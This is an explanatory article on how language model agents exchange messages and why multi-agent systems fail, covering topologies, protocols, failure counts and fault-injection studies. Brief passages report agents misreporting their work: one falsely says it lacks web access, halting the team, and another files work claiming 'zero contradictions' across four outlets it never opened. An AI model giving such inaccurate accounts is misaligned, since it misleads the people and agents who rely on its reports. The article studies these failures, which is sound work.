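# Failures and verification in communication between language model agents

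## How language model agents exchange messages

A language model agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, with instructions and usually with tools, so that it can work on a task over many steps and exchange messages. A tool is a function, such as a web search, a database query or a computer command, that the model can trigger by writing a request. Several agents that work on a task by exchanging messages make up a multi-agent system. Developers build such systems to write software, compile legal documents, handle customer requests and negotiate contracts. The agents coordinate mainly through written messages, which can get lost, be misread by the receiving agent, or be false when sent.

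### One exchange, step by step

A language model takes in text and produces text. Developers measure both in tokens, which are often only parts of words, and providers charge by the token. A model's context is all the text available to it when it produces an output. The model works only from this context and what it learned in training, so a message can affect an agent only if software puts it into that agent's context.

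Suppose four agents prepare a report on bus delays in a city. A researcher finds material, an analyst works out the figures, a writer drafts the text and a reviewer checks it. The researcher opens a bus operator's records and finds that delays fell by 8% on the eleven routes that the operator monitored, with a footnote that the winter figures are provisional. It then writes to the analyst, "Delays fell by 8%." Software takes this sentence from the researcher's output, labels it with the sender's name and inserts it into the analyst's context, alongside the analyst's instructions. The handoff is the point at which one agent's output becomes another agent's input. The analyst's model generates its output from the combined text. It treats the sentence much as it would treat a figure from a user or a search result, and starts calculating with it.

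Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, set up exchanges of this kind between agents that act for different people or organisations, such as a buyer and a seller. Each agent ran in an isolated container with its own files and credentials, and all messages went through a central relay. Agents had separate tools for listing the other agents and their advertised abilities, sending a message to one or all of them, and waiting for replies. The lead agent also had a tool for submitting the finished work, which ended the exchange. If a wait timed out, the agent received a notice instead of an error, so that two agents waiting for each other would not block the run forever.

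### What the receiver lacks

The analyst in the example has only four words. The operator's records, the footnote and whatever reasoning led the researcher to leave out the eleven routes all remain in the researcher's context. The analyst cannot tell from the sentence that there was more to know, and a recipient cannot see doubts the sender did not write down.

Software could copy the sender's whole context to the recipient, but this quickly becomes expensive, and a context has a maximum size. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) cites a developer who complained that one agent had to store information from many others and that its input grew too long. Agents therefore tend to send summaries instead. Agents that act for different organisations also have to leave out confidential information. For example,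 a law firm's agent is not allowed to give privileged documents to another firm, and a payment agent is not allowed to show a merchant its credentials.

The receiver could make up for this by asking questions or opening the source itself. But in more than 2,500 recorded runs, Shekkizhar and colleagues found no case of an agent fetching a document again or repeating a query to test another agent's factual claim, though agents did sometimes redo a calculation. One lead agent accepted website text that a peer had quoted and filed its work with the remark "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions", without opening any of the four. The researchers relied heavily on automated tagging of the runs, which they acknowledge may have missed failures, and it could presumably have missed a few checks too. Still, the absence of such checks across five recent models and eight kinds of task makes it unsafe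 to assume that a receiver will check.

Agents also often failed to ask each other for information. Whether an agent contacted its peers depended mostly on the wording of the task. An agent wrote to the peer that held a missing document when the instructions named that peer, but otherwise it often contacted nobody, even though it had access to the directory. In one antitrust task, the final document listed an expert report as "not provided" while an agent in the directory had it on file.

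### Chains, hubs and peers

A system's topology is the pattern of which agents can send messages to which others. Developers choose it when they build the system, and it determines how many times agents pass on a piece of information.

In a chain, or sequential topology, the researcher writes to the analyst, the analyst to the writer and the writer to the reviewer, which makes three handoffs. The reviewer reads in the draft that delays fell by 8% but cannot message the agent that read the operator's records.

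In a hub, or hierarchical, topology, an orchestrator agent assigns work to the other agents and collects their results. The researcher now sends its finding to the orchestrator, which may rephrase it before passing it to the analyst. This takes two handoffs, where the chain needed one. But because the orchestrator has every agent's results in its context, it can notice if the draft claims more than the researcher found.

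In a flat topology, agents message each other directly, so the reviewer can ask the researcher which routes the 8% covers. But the number of pairs that can exchange messages grows much faster than the number of agents. Four agents form six pairs, and ten form forty-five.

There is some evidence that different topologies fail differently. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes cases in which agents had to estimate probabilities. In one, a sequential pipeline produced a confident estimate although its later stages had not checked whether the earlier ones supplied any substantive evidence. In another, agents criticised one another's answers as peers, and pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view. These are single cases, so they don't show how often such failures occur. Shekkizhar and colleagues compared a central coordinator with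 direct exchange in a growing team of database specialists and found that neither did consistently better. According to *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026), most methods for diagnosing failures use the record of a run but not the topology.

### What MCP and A2A standardise

Two open standards now cover much of how agents connect to tools and to each other. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) gives the software around a model a common way to find out which tools and data sources are available and to call them. The Agent-to-Agent protocol (A2A), which the Linux Foundation has hosted since 2025, sets a common form for describing what an agent can do, sending it a message or a task, and returning the result. Without such standards, developers must write a separate connector for each pair of products. MCP can also support communication between agents. Shekkizhar and colleagues, for example, used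 it to give their agents the messaging tools.

A shared format prevents some failures. Rehman and colleagues describe a manager agent that kept passing a structured record to a tool that accepted only plain text, and the developer who reported the fault proposed a fixed message format as the solution. But a well-formed message can still be wrong or misleading, and neither protocol checks for that. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* that agents misunderstand each other even within a single framework, where they all use the same format. Shekkizhar and colleagues replaced the A2A connection with a direct relay and found that outcomes did not change systematically; they varied with message length and the number of agents. In the same runs, some facts that one agent stated plainly in a message never reached the corresponding field of either side's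 record, because nothing in the protocol compares messages with records.

As a remedy, Shekkizhar and colleagues propose extending the protocols with structured fields for what an agent can do, what it may disclose, and the provenance of a claim (a record, carried with the claim, of where it came from and what each step did to it). Such fields would give a receiver something to check, but would not ensure that the sender fills them in correctly.

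### Delivery, meaning and truth

A message can go undelivered, be misunderstood or be false, and avoiding one of these failures is not evidence that it has avoided the others.

Delivery succeeds when the full text of a message reaches the receiver's context in time to be used. Rehman and colleagues recorded a fault in which the software added the user's intact message to the history only after the model had processed the handoff, so the receiving agent found no task there.

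Meaning fails when the text arrives intact but the receiver interprets it in a way that the sender's material does not support. The analyst who applies the 8% to the whole city makes this mistake, even though the sentence came from a genuine record. Mislabeling can cause the same failure. In another recorded fault, the software marked one agent's replies as user input, so the other agents misinterpreted them.

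A message can be delivered and understood but still be false. Shekkizhar and colleagues describe an agent that reported that it had no access to the web. Its browser tool was switched off, but it could have fetched pages by running a script. The other agents received the report, understood it exactly and accepted it, and the whole team stopped trying.

Each of these failures needs a different kind of check. Software can confirm delivery with a receipt. Testing meaning requires comparing the receiver's interpretation with the information the sender had, and testing truth requires going back to the source. Only a delivery failure is at all likely to produce an error message, and even then it may not. *MAESTRO* (2026), a suite for testing multi-agent systems, reports that runs with wrong results often finish without any hard error signal. Failures that raise no alarm and let the work continue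 are called silent failures.

### How researchers have counted failures

The best-known count comes from Cemri and colleagues, who first released their study in 2025. They started from 150 traces (a trace is the full record of a run, with every message and tool call), read them closely with expert annotators and derived a list of 14 failure modes, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy or MAST. A language model, OpenAI's o1, then applied the list to a larger set of 1,642 traces from seven frameworks. Its labels agreed with those of human experts at a kappa of 0.77, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. The failures divided as follows:

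| Group in MAST | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| System design | 44.2% |
| Misalignment between agents | 32.3% |
| Verification of the task | 23.5% |

Some sources still cite an earlier split of 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%, which covers only 210 traces. In both versions the percentages add up to 100%, so they show each category's share of the recorded failures, not how often runs fail.

A label in such a count also does not necessarily identify the cause of the failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to both successful and failed runs. With the model Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66% of the failed runs and 14% of the successful ones, which makes it a plausible cause. But needless repetition of steps appeared in more than half of both. People also find it hard to identify causes. For *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), three annotators independently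 read failed traces and named the agent and the step responsible. Before discussion, their agreement was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale similar to kappa. In *MAESTRO*, model judges, which are language models that grade the output of others, sometimes disagreed about detailed causes even when given identical inputs.

Rehman and colleagues used a different method and got a very different result, with communication issues making up 2.6% of the 944 issues they classified. They started with 22,848 closed issues, which are reports and requests that users and developers post on a project's page, from 21 open-source multi-agent projects. A language model picked out 2,335 that seemed to concern several agents working together, and manual review reduced these to 944. The largest category was orchestration and execution (22.0%), followed by memory and state (14.7%).

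Much of the gap between the 2.6% and the 32.3% comes from how the two studies define their categories, so the figures should not be treated as rival estimates, and the 2.6% does not show that communication seldom fails. Rehman and colleagues reserve "communication" for faults such as malformed messages and broken connections. They file 62 coordination and handoff problems under orchestration, and under memory they file 42 cases of lost shared context and 36 in which agents saw different versions of the same state. Together with the communication category, these come to about 165 issues, a little over 17% of the total. Their analysis of causes also defines communication narrowly. It accounts for 6.9% of the causes they identified, but they count messages sent to the wrong place and data missing from a handoff as workflow problems.

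MAST, if anything, overcounts communication failures, because its misalignment group includes agents whose actions contradict their own stated reasoning, which need not involve a message. The group's narrower modes are small. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* attributes 1.9% to ignoring another agent's input, 2.2% to restarting a conversation and 6.8% to failing to ask for clarification. It presents these as results from its own runs, but its total for the group matches MAST's 32.3%, so they are probably Cemri and colleagues' figures. Either way, a single narrow mode in MAST is about as large as the whole communication category in the issue study.

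The rest of the gap probably comes from the difference between traces and developer-filed issues. A trace contains everything the agents wrote, including false claims that nobody noticed. Developers report faults after seeing something break, so they are unlikely to report silent failures. One issue may also represent a fault that spoiled thousands of runs, whereas annotators of traces count a fault each time it occurs. The 944 issues also include feature requests (13.2%) and complaints about documentation (2.8%), which have no counterpart in MAST and lower the share of every other category. Neither study divides the number of failures by the number of messages sent, so neither gives the chance that a particular message will fail.

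## What a message must contain for the receiver to decide correctly

A receiver can get a message in full, understand it, and be right to believe it, but still decide wrongly because the message lacks information the decision depends on. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, separate three requirements. Sufficiency means the message format preserves the information the decision needs. Selection means the sender picks out and sends the relevant evidence. Utilisation means the receiver draws the right conclusion from what it gets.

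### Two correct reports that settle nothing

Suppose a customer orders a part with one of two connector types, and the supplier delivers a part with either type. All four combinations are equally likely. One agent sees only the order, another sees only the delivery, and a third party wants to know whether the connectors match.

The agent with the order sees type A. The delivered part is type A half the time, so the agent reports a 50% chance of a match. It would have reported 50% for type B as well. The agent with the delivery also reports 50%, for the same reason. Both reports are correct, but the third party learns nothing from them, because they would be the same for all four combinations of types. If the agents name the connector types instead, the third party can tell for certain whether the part matches the order.

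Chu and Shen measure what such reports leave out. They score forecasts by log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. The unit is the nat. A forecaster who was certain and right scores 0, one who gave the true outcome a probability of 50% scores log 2, about 0.69, and one who gave it 1% scores about 4.6. The conditional entropy, H, is the lowest average log loss that a forecaster could reach with a given body of information. Mutual information, I, is the amount by which this lowest loss falls when the forecaster learns something more.

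Let Y be the outcome, S the information that all the agents share, U their private evidence, and P* the exact probabilities that they would report from that evidence. The reporting loss is then

H(Y | S, P*) − H(Y | S, U) = I(Y; U | S, P*)

The left side compares the best forecast from the reports with the best forecast from the evidence. The right side is what someone who already has the reports would still gain by seeing the evidence. The two are equal because the reports follow from the evidence, so anyone who has the evidence learns nothing from the reports. In the connector example, the best forecast from the reports is 50%, with a loss of log 2, and the best forecast from the types has a loss of 0. The reporting loss is therefore log 2, the most any yes-or-no question allows. A better model cannot reduce this loss, because P* already assumes that the agents report perfectly.

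### When a probability is enough

Probabilities suffice when the agents' private observations are independent of one another, given the outcome and whatever information the agents share. In Chu and Shen's monitoring task, a machine has a 50% chance of being faulty. Three agents each read a separate sensor that is right 70% of the time, and all of them see the result of an inspection that is right 75% of the time. If the inspection and all three sensors indicate a fault, each agent combines the inspection with its own sensor and reports 87.5%, or odds of 7 to 1. Multiplying the three odds gives 343 to 1, but this counts the inspection three times. Dividing twice by the inspection's odds of 3 to 1 leaves about 38 to 1, or 97%, which is what someone with all four readings would conclude. Averaging the three reports would give only 87.5%. With two sizes of the open model Qwen3.5 as agents, this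 corrected pooling gave the exact answer for all 32 patterns of readings.

Pooling fails on the compatibility task, which extends the connector example. An order and a product each specify a connector, a capacity and a temperature rating, and the product fits if the connector matches and both ratings are high enough. Corrected pooling judged 44 of 60 combinations correctly. When the agents' messages contained the specifications, the final reader judged all 60 correctly. Both Qwen models had reported the exact probabilities, so their errors came from the message format. The score of 44 overstates how useful the reports were, because only 18 of the 64 possible combinations fit under the task's rules, and always answering "incompatible" would get between 42 and 46 of the 60 right.

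Chu and Shen also tested whether the formula predicts the size of the damage. They built nine versions of a task with different reporting losses and measured how much worse pooling did than a reader with all the facts. For the larger Qwen model, the measured penalty was within 0.020 nats of the prediction in every version. The smaller model's penalty was further off, partly because its probability estimates were inaccurate and partly because 19 of its 288 answers as a reader were invalid.

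A probability is still a richer message than a bare recommendation. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably* for a stylised task in which two agents, Alice and Bob, take turns. The chance that an action is right starts at 50% and then moves up or down by 20, 15 and 10 points. Alice holds the clues to the first and third moves and Bob holds the clue to the second, but the direction of each move also depends on all the clues before it. Suppose the first move is up, so Alice reports 70%. Bob's clue turns the second move down, and he reports 55%. Alice works out Bob's clue from that number, adds her own, and finds that the third move is also down. The final figure is 45%, so the action is more likely wrong than right. If they had exchanged only recommendations, Bob would have said yes at 55%, and Alice, unable to work out his clue from that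 answer, would have stuck with her own yes. With these numbers, recommendations lead to the wrong choice a quarter of the time.

The probabilities work here because each one corresponds to exactly one set of clues, so the receiver can infer the evidence from the number. In the connector example, the receiver cannot do this because every set of clues gives the same number. The probabilities also have to be accurate. When Shi and colleagues gave a maze task to pretrained language models, the probabilities the models wrote were often no better than recommended actions. Performance improved consistently once the researchers corrected the reports using a record of how often past reports had been right. So a developer who asks agents to attach a confidence score to a conclusion should not expect the score to replace the evidence.

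### Asking before answering

Sending all the evidence would avoid the problem, but messages have limits, so the sender has to choose what to include. In one failure from *EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark for simulated household agents, an agent knew which table a glass had to go to and could message only one peer. It tried twice to message a different agent, and the system blocked both attempts. Its only delivered message was about closing a chest and didn't mention which table the glass had to go to.

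That agent had some idea of the goal, but in Chu and Shen's lookup task the sender may have none. One agent holds a manual that lists, for each of K error codes, whether the machine needs service. Another agent knows which code has come up. If the manual holder has to write first, it doesn't know which entry matters, so a reliable message needs on the order of K bits, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If the other agent names the code first, that takes about log2 K bits (rounded up), and the reply takes one. The total for 64 codes is 7 bits instead of about 64, and for 1,024 codes it is 11 instead of about 1,024. These are standard results from communication complexity, the branch of computer science that studies how much two parties must communicate to compute something together.

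Chu and Shen tested whether language models get this benefit in practice. They generated 50 manuals with 16 entries and 50 with 64, and allowed a total of 64 tokens for delivered messages. In the one-way version, a fixed rule sent as many labelled entries as fitted. The final reader answered 74 of 100 cases correctly, but the entry it needed had arrived in only 29, so at least 45 of the correct answers were guesses. When the agent with the code wrote first, both Qwen models answered all 100 cases correctly. In a control using the same cases, with the code visible to everyone from the start, both methods scored 100, so the advantage came from telling the manual holder what to look for.

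Letting a model choose the entries made one-way messages worse. The larger Qwen model sent 4.9 entries on average, although there was room for seven, and scored 69. The smaller one sent 2.8 and scored 66. In a version of the compatibility task where agents wrote in turn, every error also came with a missing specification. This was partly because the first agent's instructions advised it to send at most two facts, although it had room for all three of its relevant ones.

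Asking first is not always necessary. A whole manual of 64 entries, written compactly as hexadecimal digits, took no more than 33 tokens together with the code, and the reader got all 50 sampled cases right without any exchange. Asking first also took three model calls instead of one, and agents sometimes failed to ask. Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model from Google, left out the code in 32 of 50 exchanges, mostly by sending a valid but empty message, and scored 35 out of 50, compared with 37 for one-way messages. The reader answered correctly in all 16 cases where it received both the code and the right entry. The smaller Qwen model also occasionally sent nothing. All 18 of its errors in the versions where agents wrote in turn occurred when the code was missing, and in 17 of them the reader answered with complete certainty. When an empty request leads to a confident answer, the failure is silent,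 but software could easily catch it by rejecting empty messages.

The receiver can also say what it needs first when agents pass on parts of a model's internal state instead of written text, as in *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (2026). The receiver sends a query that is separate from the sender's own task, so one sender can answer several receivers that need different things from the same material.

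### Complete messages and wrong answers

Chu and Shen also tried manuals with 1,024 entries. In hexadecimal, the whole manual and the code fitted into 256 tokens, so the reader had everything it needed. The larger Qwen model still answered only 22 of 25 cases correctly, while asking first gave 25 of 25. They then repeated the run with identical messages but let the model produce up to 32,768 tokens of reasoning before answering, instead of 4,096. It got all 25 right. Three errors are too few to estimate a rate, but the repeat shows that a reader can receive a complete message and still answer wrongly because its reasoning limit is too low.

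These results come from synthetic tasks with structured messages and three small open models, and Chu and Shen leave open how far they generalise. The limits on what a format can carry are mathematical and hold for any model. How often a model fails to ask or misreads a table will vary, and the best current models may well make both errors less often.

Utilisation failures also appear with larger models and more realistic work. In *Bayes-Sufficient Compression Is Not Enough*, Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2026) saved one model's messages about programming tasks and gave the same messages to eight different receivers, so any difference in results had to come from the receivers. Each receiver had to name the right item to work on, such as a file, and the right kind of action. DeepSeek-R1 found the item in 73% of cases and, having found it, almost always chose the right action. GLM-5 found the item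 in 74% of cases but then chose the right action only 55% of the time. MiniMax-M2.5 chose the right action in only 5% of the cases where it had found the item. In a separate check, models that found the right item but chose the wrong action had chosen to read a file where the benchmark expected an edit. Reading a file before changing it may be reasonable, so some of these errors may reflect the scoring more than a misunderstanding.

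The wording of a message matters too. When Xie and colleagues recoded messages without changing what they were about, accuracy fell by 13.5 percentage points on a customer-service benchmark and by 6 on the programming benchmark, but did not change on a test of function calls. With one pair of Qwen models, a short message from the agent with the wider view raised accuracy on the programming tasks from 63% to 78%, but the same arrangement lowered accuracy to 65% on ToolSandbox, a test of tool use in which the receiver already scored 89% on its own.

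Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Silo-Bench* that using information is the main bottleneck when data are spread over many agents. They divided the input of 30 computing tasks, such as finding a maximum or sorting a list, among 2 to 100 agents. The best of three open models, DeepSeek-V3.1, succeeded in 37% of runs. On the easiest tasks it had a partial score of 88% but a success rate of 62%, and the researchers take the gap to mean that the agents had nearly all the information but failed to combine it. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the partial score on those tasks is the share of agents whose answers are close to correct, while a run succeeds only if every agent is right. There would also be a gap if one agent in ten never received the data.

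### Facts that only one agent holds

In many group decisions, no agent knows that there is anything to ask about, whereas in the lookup task one agent knows exactly what to ask. Social psychologists study this situation with hidden-profile tasks. The facts that everyone holds favour a wrong option, and the facts that reveal the right one are divided among the group, with one or a few per person. Participants don't know which of their facts the others also hold.

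*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a benchmark of 65 such tasks. In one, four agents must choose where to evacuate people. All four know that West City has hotels ready and lies across a bridge, and that East Town has shelter and volunteers and lies beyond a tunnel. They also know that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill and that the school there lacks privacy, so North Hill looks worst. But one agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth that a massive fire blocks the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the road to North Hill. No single fact looks decisive, so an agent has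 little reason to think that it should mention its own.

Across 15 models, groups chose correctly in 30.1% of cases after discussion, compared with 80.7% for single agents with all the facts. Most of the tasks have three options, so the groups did about as well as random guessing. On three of the tasks the researchers also tested people, whose accuracy rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% after it, compared with 60.4% when they had all the facts. GPT-4.1 agents rose from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% when they had all the facts. People therefore find this hard too, though they may be better at bringing up their facts. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) compared human and model groups on a logic puzzle about which cards to turn over. Cards that only one member had picked at first almost always came up early in the human groups' discussions, but often never came up in the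 model groups'.

Li and colleagues then used 18 of the tasks to test where the process breaks down. In one condition, each agent had to disclose all its facts in the first round. In another, a "secretary" agent summarised each round. In a third, agents spent two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts each and giving a reason the leading option might be wrong, then summed up the evidence before voting.

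| Condition | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Free discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Secretary summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Structured exchange | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Forced disclosure of all facts | 92.6% | 98.2% |

Once the facts were shared, the agents combined them almost without error, so the failure here was in selecting which facts to share. A few short facts are much easier to combine than the long lists in *Silo-Bench*. Instructing the agents to share all information helped less, bringing GPT-4.1 to 46.7% on the three original tasks.

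These models are now more than a year old, but a recent one behaves much the same way. In *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong*, Imel, Charradi and colleagues (2026) ran HiddenBench with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It chose correctly in 90% of cases when given every fact, but in only 26% when given the full transcript of a group discussion. It reached 36% with no notes, so reading the discussion lowered its accuracy. The agents had stated only 1.7% of the privately held facts in full. This figure is based on text matching, which misses paraphrases, and those were likely because the agents had to keep to one or two sentences. Still, the low accuracy from the transcripts suggests that the substance of the facts was missing too. Asking agents to state their evidence before making a recommendation raised the accuracy of decisions from the transcript by 25 points for Llama-3.1-8B, but had no detectable effect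 for Qwen2.5-7B.

An agent that passes on only what it alone knows can mislead the receiver, because those facts may favour a worse option. This problem does not arise in HiddenBench, which is built so that the rare facts are always the useful ones. Imel and colleagues therefore wrote 60 decision problems in which they could vary who held which fact. Some facts were decoys, meaning that they were true and relevant but favoured a worse option. In one problem, a hospital is choosing a scanner supplier, and one bidder has passed every safety inspection but took nine days to answer urgent repair calls. The inspection record is a decoy. The researchers then gave a final decision-maker only some of the facts. With Qwen2.5-7B, keeping the rarest facts gave 97% accuracy when the helpful facts were private and the decoys shared, but 22% when the helpful facts were shared and the decoys private. Averaged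 over all arrangements, it did no better than keeping facts at random. Keeping the relevant facts did better on average but also kept decoys. Accuracy depended mainly on how strongly the remaining facts favoured the right option, which a sender cannot judge without already knowing the answer.

The decision-maker also gave more weight to facts that carried the names of several agents. The experimenters had given the shared facts to every agent, so the extra names were not additional evidence. When the helpful facts were private and the decoys were shared, removing the names raised DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's accuracy from 73% to 97%, even though it had every fact in both cases. When the helpful facts were the shared ones, removing the names lowered Qwen's accuracy by 11 points.

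## Messages that arrive late, incomplete or not at all

A receiver may get only part of a message even when the sender has chosen the right evidence and worded it well. Suppose the researcher in the bus example writes to the analyst, "Delays fell by 8%. This covers only the eleven routes that the operator monitored, and the winter figures are provisional." If the second sentence is lost in transit, the analyst again has only "Delays fell by 8%", though this time the researcher is not at fault.

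### What an ordinary network catches

Computer networks lose and damage data all the time, and users seldom notice. The sending computer splits the data into numbered packets and gives each one a checksum, a short number calculated from the packet's contents. The receiving computer repeats the calculation, discards the packet if the two numbers differ, and acknowledges it if they match. If the sender receives no acknowledgement before a timer runs out, it sends the packet again.

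These checks cover only the data that a program passes to the network. If a program receives half a message and forwards it, the network delivers that half without error. With structured data, the next program can often detect the loss, because a record without its closing bracket is unreadable and one without a required field breaks the agreed format. Missing English text is harder to detect, because a paragraph has no required number of sentences. If a message is cut off after "Delays fell by 8%.", the remaining text is still grammatical and plausible, and it answers the question.

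*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) explains why a better network cannot close this gap. Its example is a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The network can damage the file, but so can a faulty disk, a copying error in memory or a crash halfway through. The paper's solution is to read the finished copy back from the second computer's disk and compare the whole file's checksum with the original's. The program needs this check however reliable the network is, and with the check in place, a better network only reduces the number of retries. Under the end-to-end principle, the final check has to happen in the programs at the two ends, because only they have the information needed to tell whether the result is correct.

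"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a case at MIT in which a network verified a checksum on every hop between gateways. One gateway had a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes as it copied data internally, where the checksums did not protect it. Programmers had assumed the network was reliable, and an operating system's source files passed through the gateway repeatedly. The owners of the corrupted files had to compare them with old listings by hand.

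Delivery receipts have the same weakness, because they confirm only that a message reached the other computer, while the sender usually wants to know whether the program there acted on it. A checksum over the whole message would catch the analyst's missing sentence if the sentence was lost after the sender's software calculated the checksum. If it was lost earlier, the receiver can notice only by knowing what the message should have contained.

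### Where the faults went in

*When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what such faults do to teams of agents. It began with a taxonomy of 29 categories, drawn from 31 standards and earlier studies. Twenty of the categories describe where a fault starts, from damaged cables to broken connections. Seven describe what the receiver sees: a message that is late, missing, changed in meaning, incomplete or unreadable, repeated, out of order or out of date, or in the wrong format. The last two describe the effect on the system. In one, work stalls or repeats, and in the other, agents accept degraded evidence, plans or decisions.

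The same network fault can produce different symptoms, or none. In 3,600 runs with faults in the lower layers of the network, 36% showed none of the tracked symptoms. A fixed delay caused a late message in 58.3% of cases and a timeout in the rest. When packets were corrupted, no agent was recorded accepting corrupted content. This suggests that when a message arrives with its meaning changed, the software that queues, labels and assembles messages is a more likely cause than the lower network layers.

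The main experiment therefore put faults directly into the messages. It used 100 tasks from five domains: an online shop, an administration site, a discussion forum, software repair and office work. The researchers built three topologies in AutoGen, an open-source framework for multi-agent systems, and ran each with DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B. Their software intercepted messages before the receiver read them, at one of three points: the action request, which tells an agent what to do or which tool to use; the observation, which returns the result from a tool or website; or the evidence handoff, which passes the findings to the agent that verifies them or makes the decision. The researchers left the first message alone because losing it could prevent the agents from starting.

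Each task ran without a fault, with a lost action request, and with each of five faults in the handoff of evidence. The evidence could be lost, arrive after its deadline, be replaced by an older message, change in meaning, or lose some of its content while remaining readable. With three repetitions of each setup, this made 18,900 runs. The network tests, trials of protective measures, and further runs with faulty observations brought the total to more than 29,000.

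To trace the effects of each fault, the researchers first confirmed that it had occurred by comparing the message as sent with the message as delivered. They excluded 318 of 16,200 cases in which it had not occurred, usually a sign that the run had ended too early. They then followed the affected information through the record to see whether a later agent used it or a later step failed because it was missing. They judged the final result separately. Runs without faults went through the same interception software, which left their messages unchanged.

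### Failures with and without a signal

Of the 15,882 faults that took effect, 89.4% had a recorded consequence for later work and 80.2% ended in task failure. In 1,457 runs the agents succeeded despite a recorded consequence.

Some of the tasks counted in the 80.2% would have failed anyway, but the faults caused most of the failures. Zhou and colleagues compared each faulted run with its fault-free counterpart. Where the counterpart had succeeded, the faulted run failed in 96.5% to 97.2% of cases in the sequential and hierarchical topologies, depending on the model, and in 36.8% to 61.6% in the flat one. In a smaller test on forum tasks, agents succeeded in 77.8% of runs without faults, in 44.4% when part of the evidence was missing and in 33.3% when its meaning had changed.

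However, a run counted as a failure if required evidence was missing, even when the final answer matched the expected one. This happened in one forum task, where a message lost three required evidence fields and the verifying agent accepted it. Such strict scoring makes sense where somebody must be able to check the answer, but it gives a higher failure rate than counting only wrong answers would.

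That run was also a silent failure. Among the 8,335 failures with complete detection records, 20.7% were silent, and the share depended heavily on the fault:

| Fault | Silent share of failures |
|---|---|
| Part of the evidence missing | 76.2% |
| Meaning of the evidence changed | 26.3% |
| Older message delivered instead | 10.0% |
| Action request lost | 2.3% |
| Evidence lost or past its deadline | 0% |

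Partial content alone accounted for 69.6% of the silent failures. When a whole message is missing, some step usually cannot continue, which the software registers, but a shortened message still gives the next agent something to work with. About a third of all failures lacked complete detection records, so the overall share of 20.7% is less certain than the very large differences between faults.

Single agents show a similar pattern when their tools fail. In *AgentCheck*, Mazumder and Lia (2026) ran five agent configurations through ten scenarios for each of twelve faults. When a tool timed out, the agents handled an average of 8.6 of 10 scenarios correctly, acknowledging the problem without inventing a result. When a tool returned an empty result with no error, they handled only 4.2 correctly, often treating missing information as proof that there was nothing to find. In another scenario,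 the user asked for India's most recent population figure and the tool returned the 2011 census. Three of the five agents presented it as current, although the tool's response included the year. Mazumder and Lia wrote the scenarios for these silent failures themselves and advise treating the finding as a hypothesis. Results from AgentChaos, a tool that injects faults into model providers' replies, are consistent with it. Truncated and empty replies spread silently, and attempts to diagnose truncation were right only 4.3% of the time.

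### A second path for the evidence

Under faults, the flat topology succeeded in 53.0% of runs, compared with 3.3% for the sequential topology and 3.2% for the hierarchical. The overall failure rate of 80.2% is essentially the average of the three topologies' failure rates, so testing only the sequential topology would have given a failure rate of about 97%.

In the sequential topology, a planner instructs a worker, whose evidence goes to a verifier and then to a decision agent. The flat topology keeps this chain and adds only one direct link, which carries a copy of the worker's evidence to the decision agent, so "flat" here doesn't mean that all the agents can write to each other. In the hierarchical topology, a supervisor delegates the task, receives the evidence and decides.

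The interception software altered the copy that went through the verifier and left the direct link alone. The flat topology therefore had a large advantage when the evidence handoff was lost (about 66.5 percentage points) or changed in meaning (about 42 points). When the fault affected an action request or an observation, the advantage was less than one point, because the worker had no good evidence to copy. The experiment shows the value of a second copy that travels by a separate route, but not that agents are safer when they can all message each other.

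Agents can also get missing information again later. The figures below are for DeepSeek V4 Flash on the administration site. They include only tasks that it completed without the fault, so the completion rate without the fault is 100% in every cell.

| Lost message | Sequential | Hierarchical | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action request | 90.7% | 94.6% | 87.0% |
| Observation | 72.2% | 62.5% | 75.9% |
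| Evidence handoff | 0% | 0% | 94.4% |

Here the worker looks at tables on the site over several steps, so a lost observation may not matter if another table arrives later. In the sequential and hierarchical runs, a later table arrived in 82 of 110 cases, and 74 of those 82 succeeded. The other 28 all failed. The worker has finished looking by the time of the evidence handoff, and no run contained another tool call after it. The forum, software and office tasks provided no similar opportunity to recover, and every run of these tasks that lost an action request or an observation failed.

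Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, found a comparable benefit from keeping messages where every agent can read them. They removed essential details from what agents passed on. MetaGPT, a system for writing code that stores its messages in a shared pool, still solved more than 90% of the tasks it could solve without faults. Camel, in which two agents take turns, solved about 67%. The two systems worked on different tasks, programming and online shopping, so the shared pool may not explain the whole difference.

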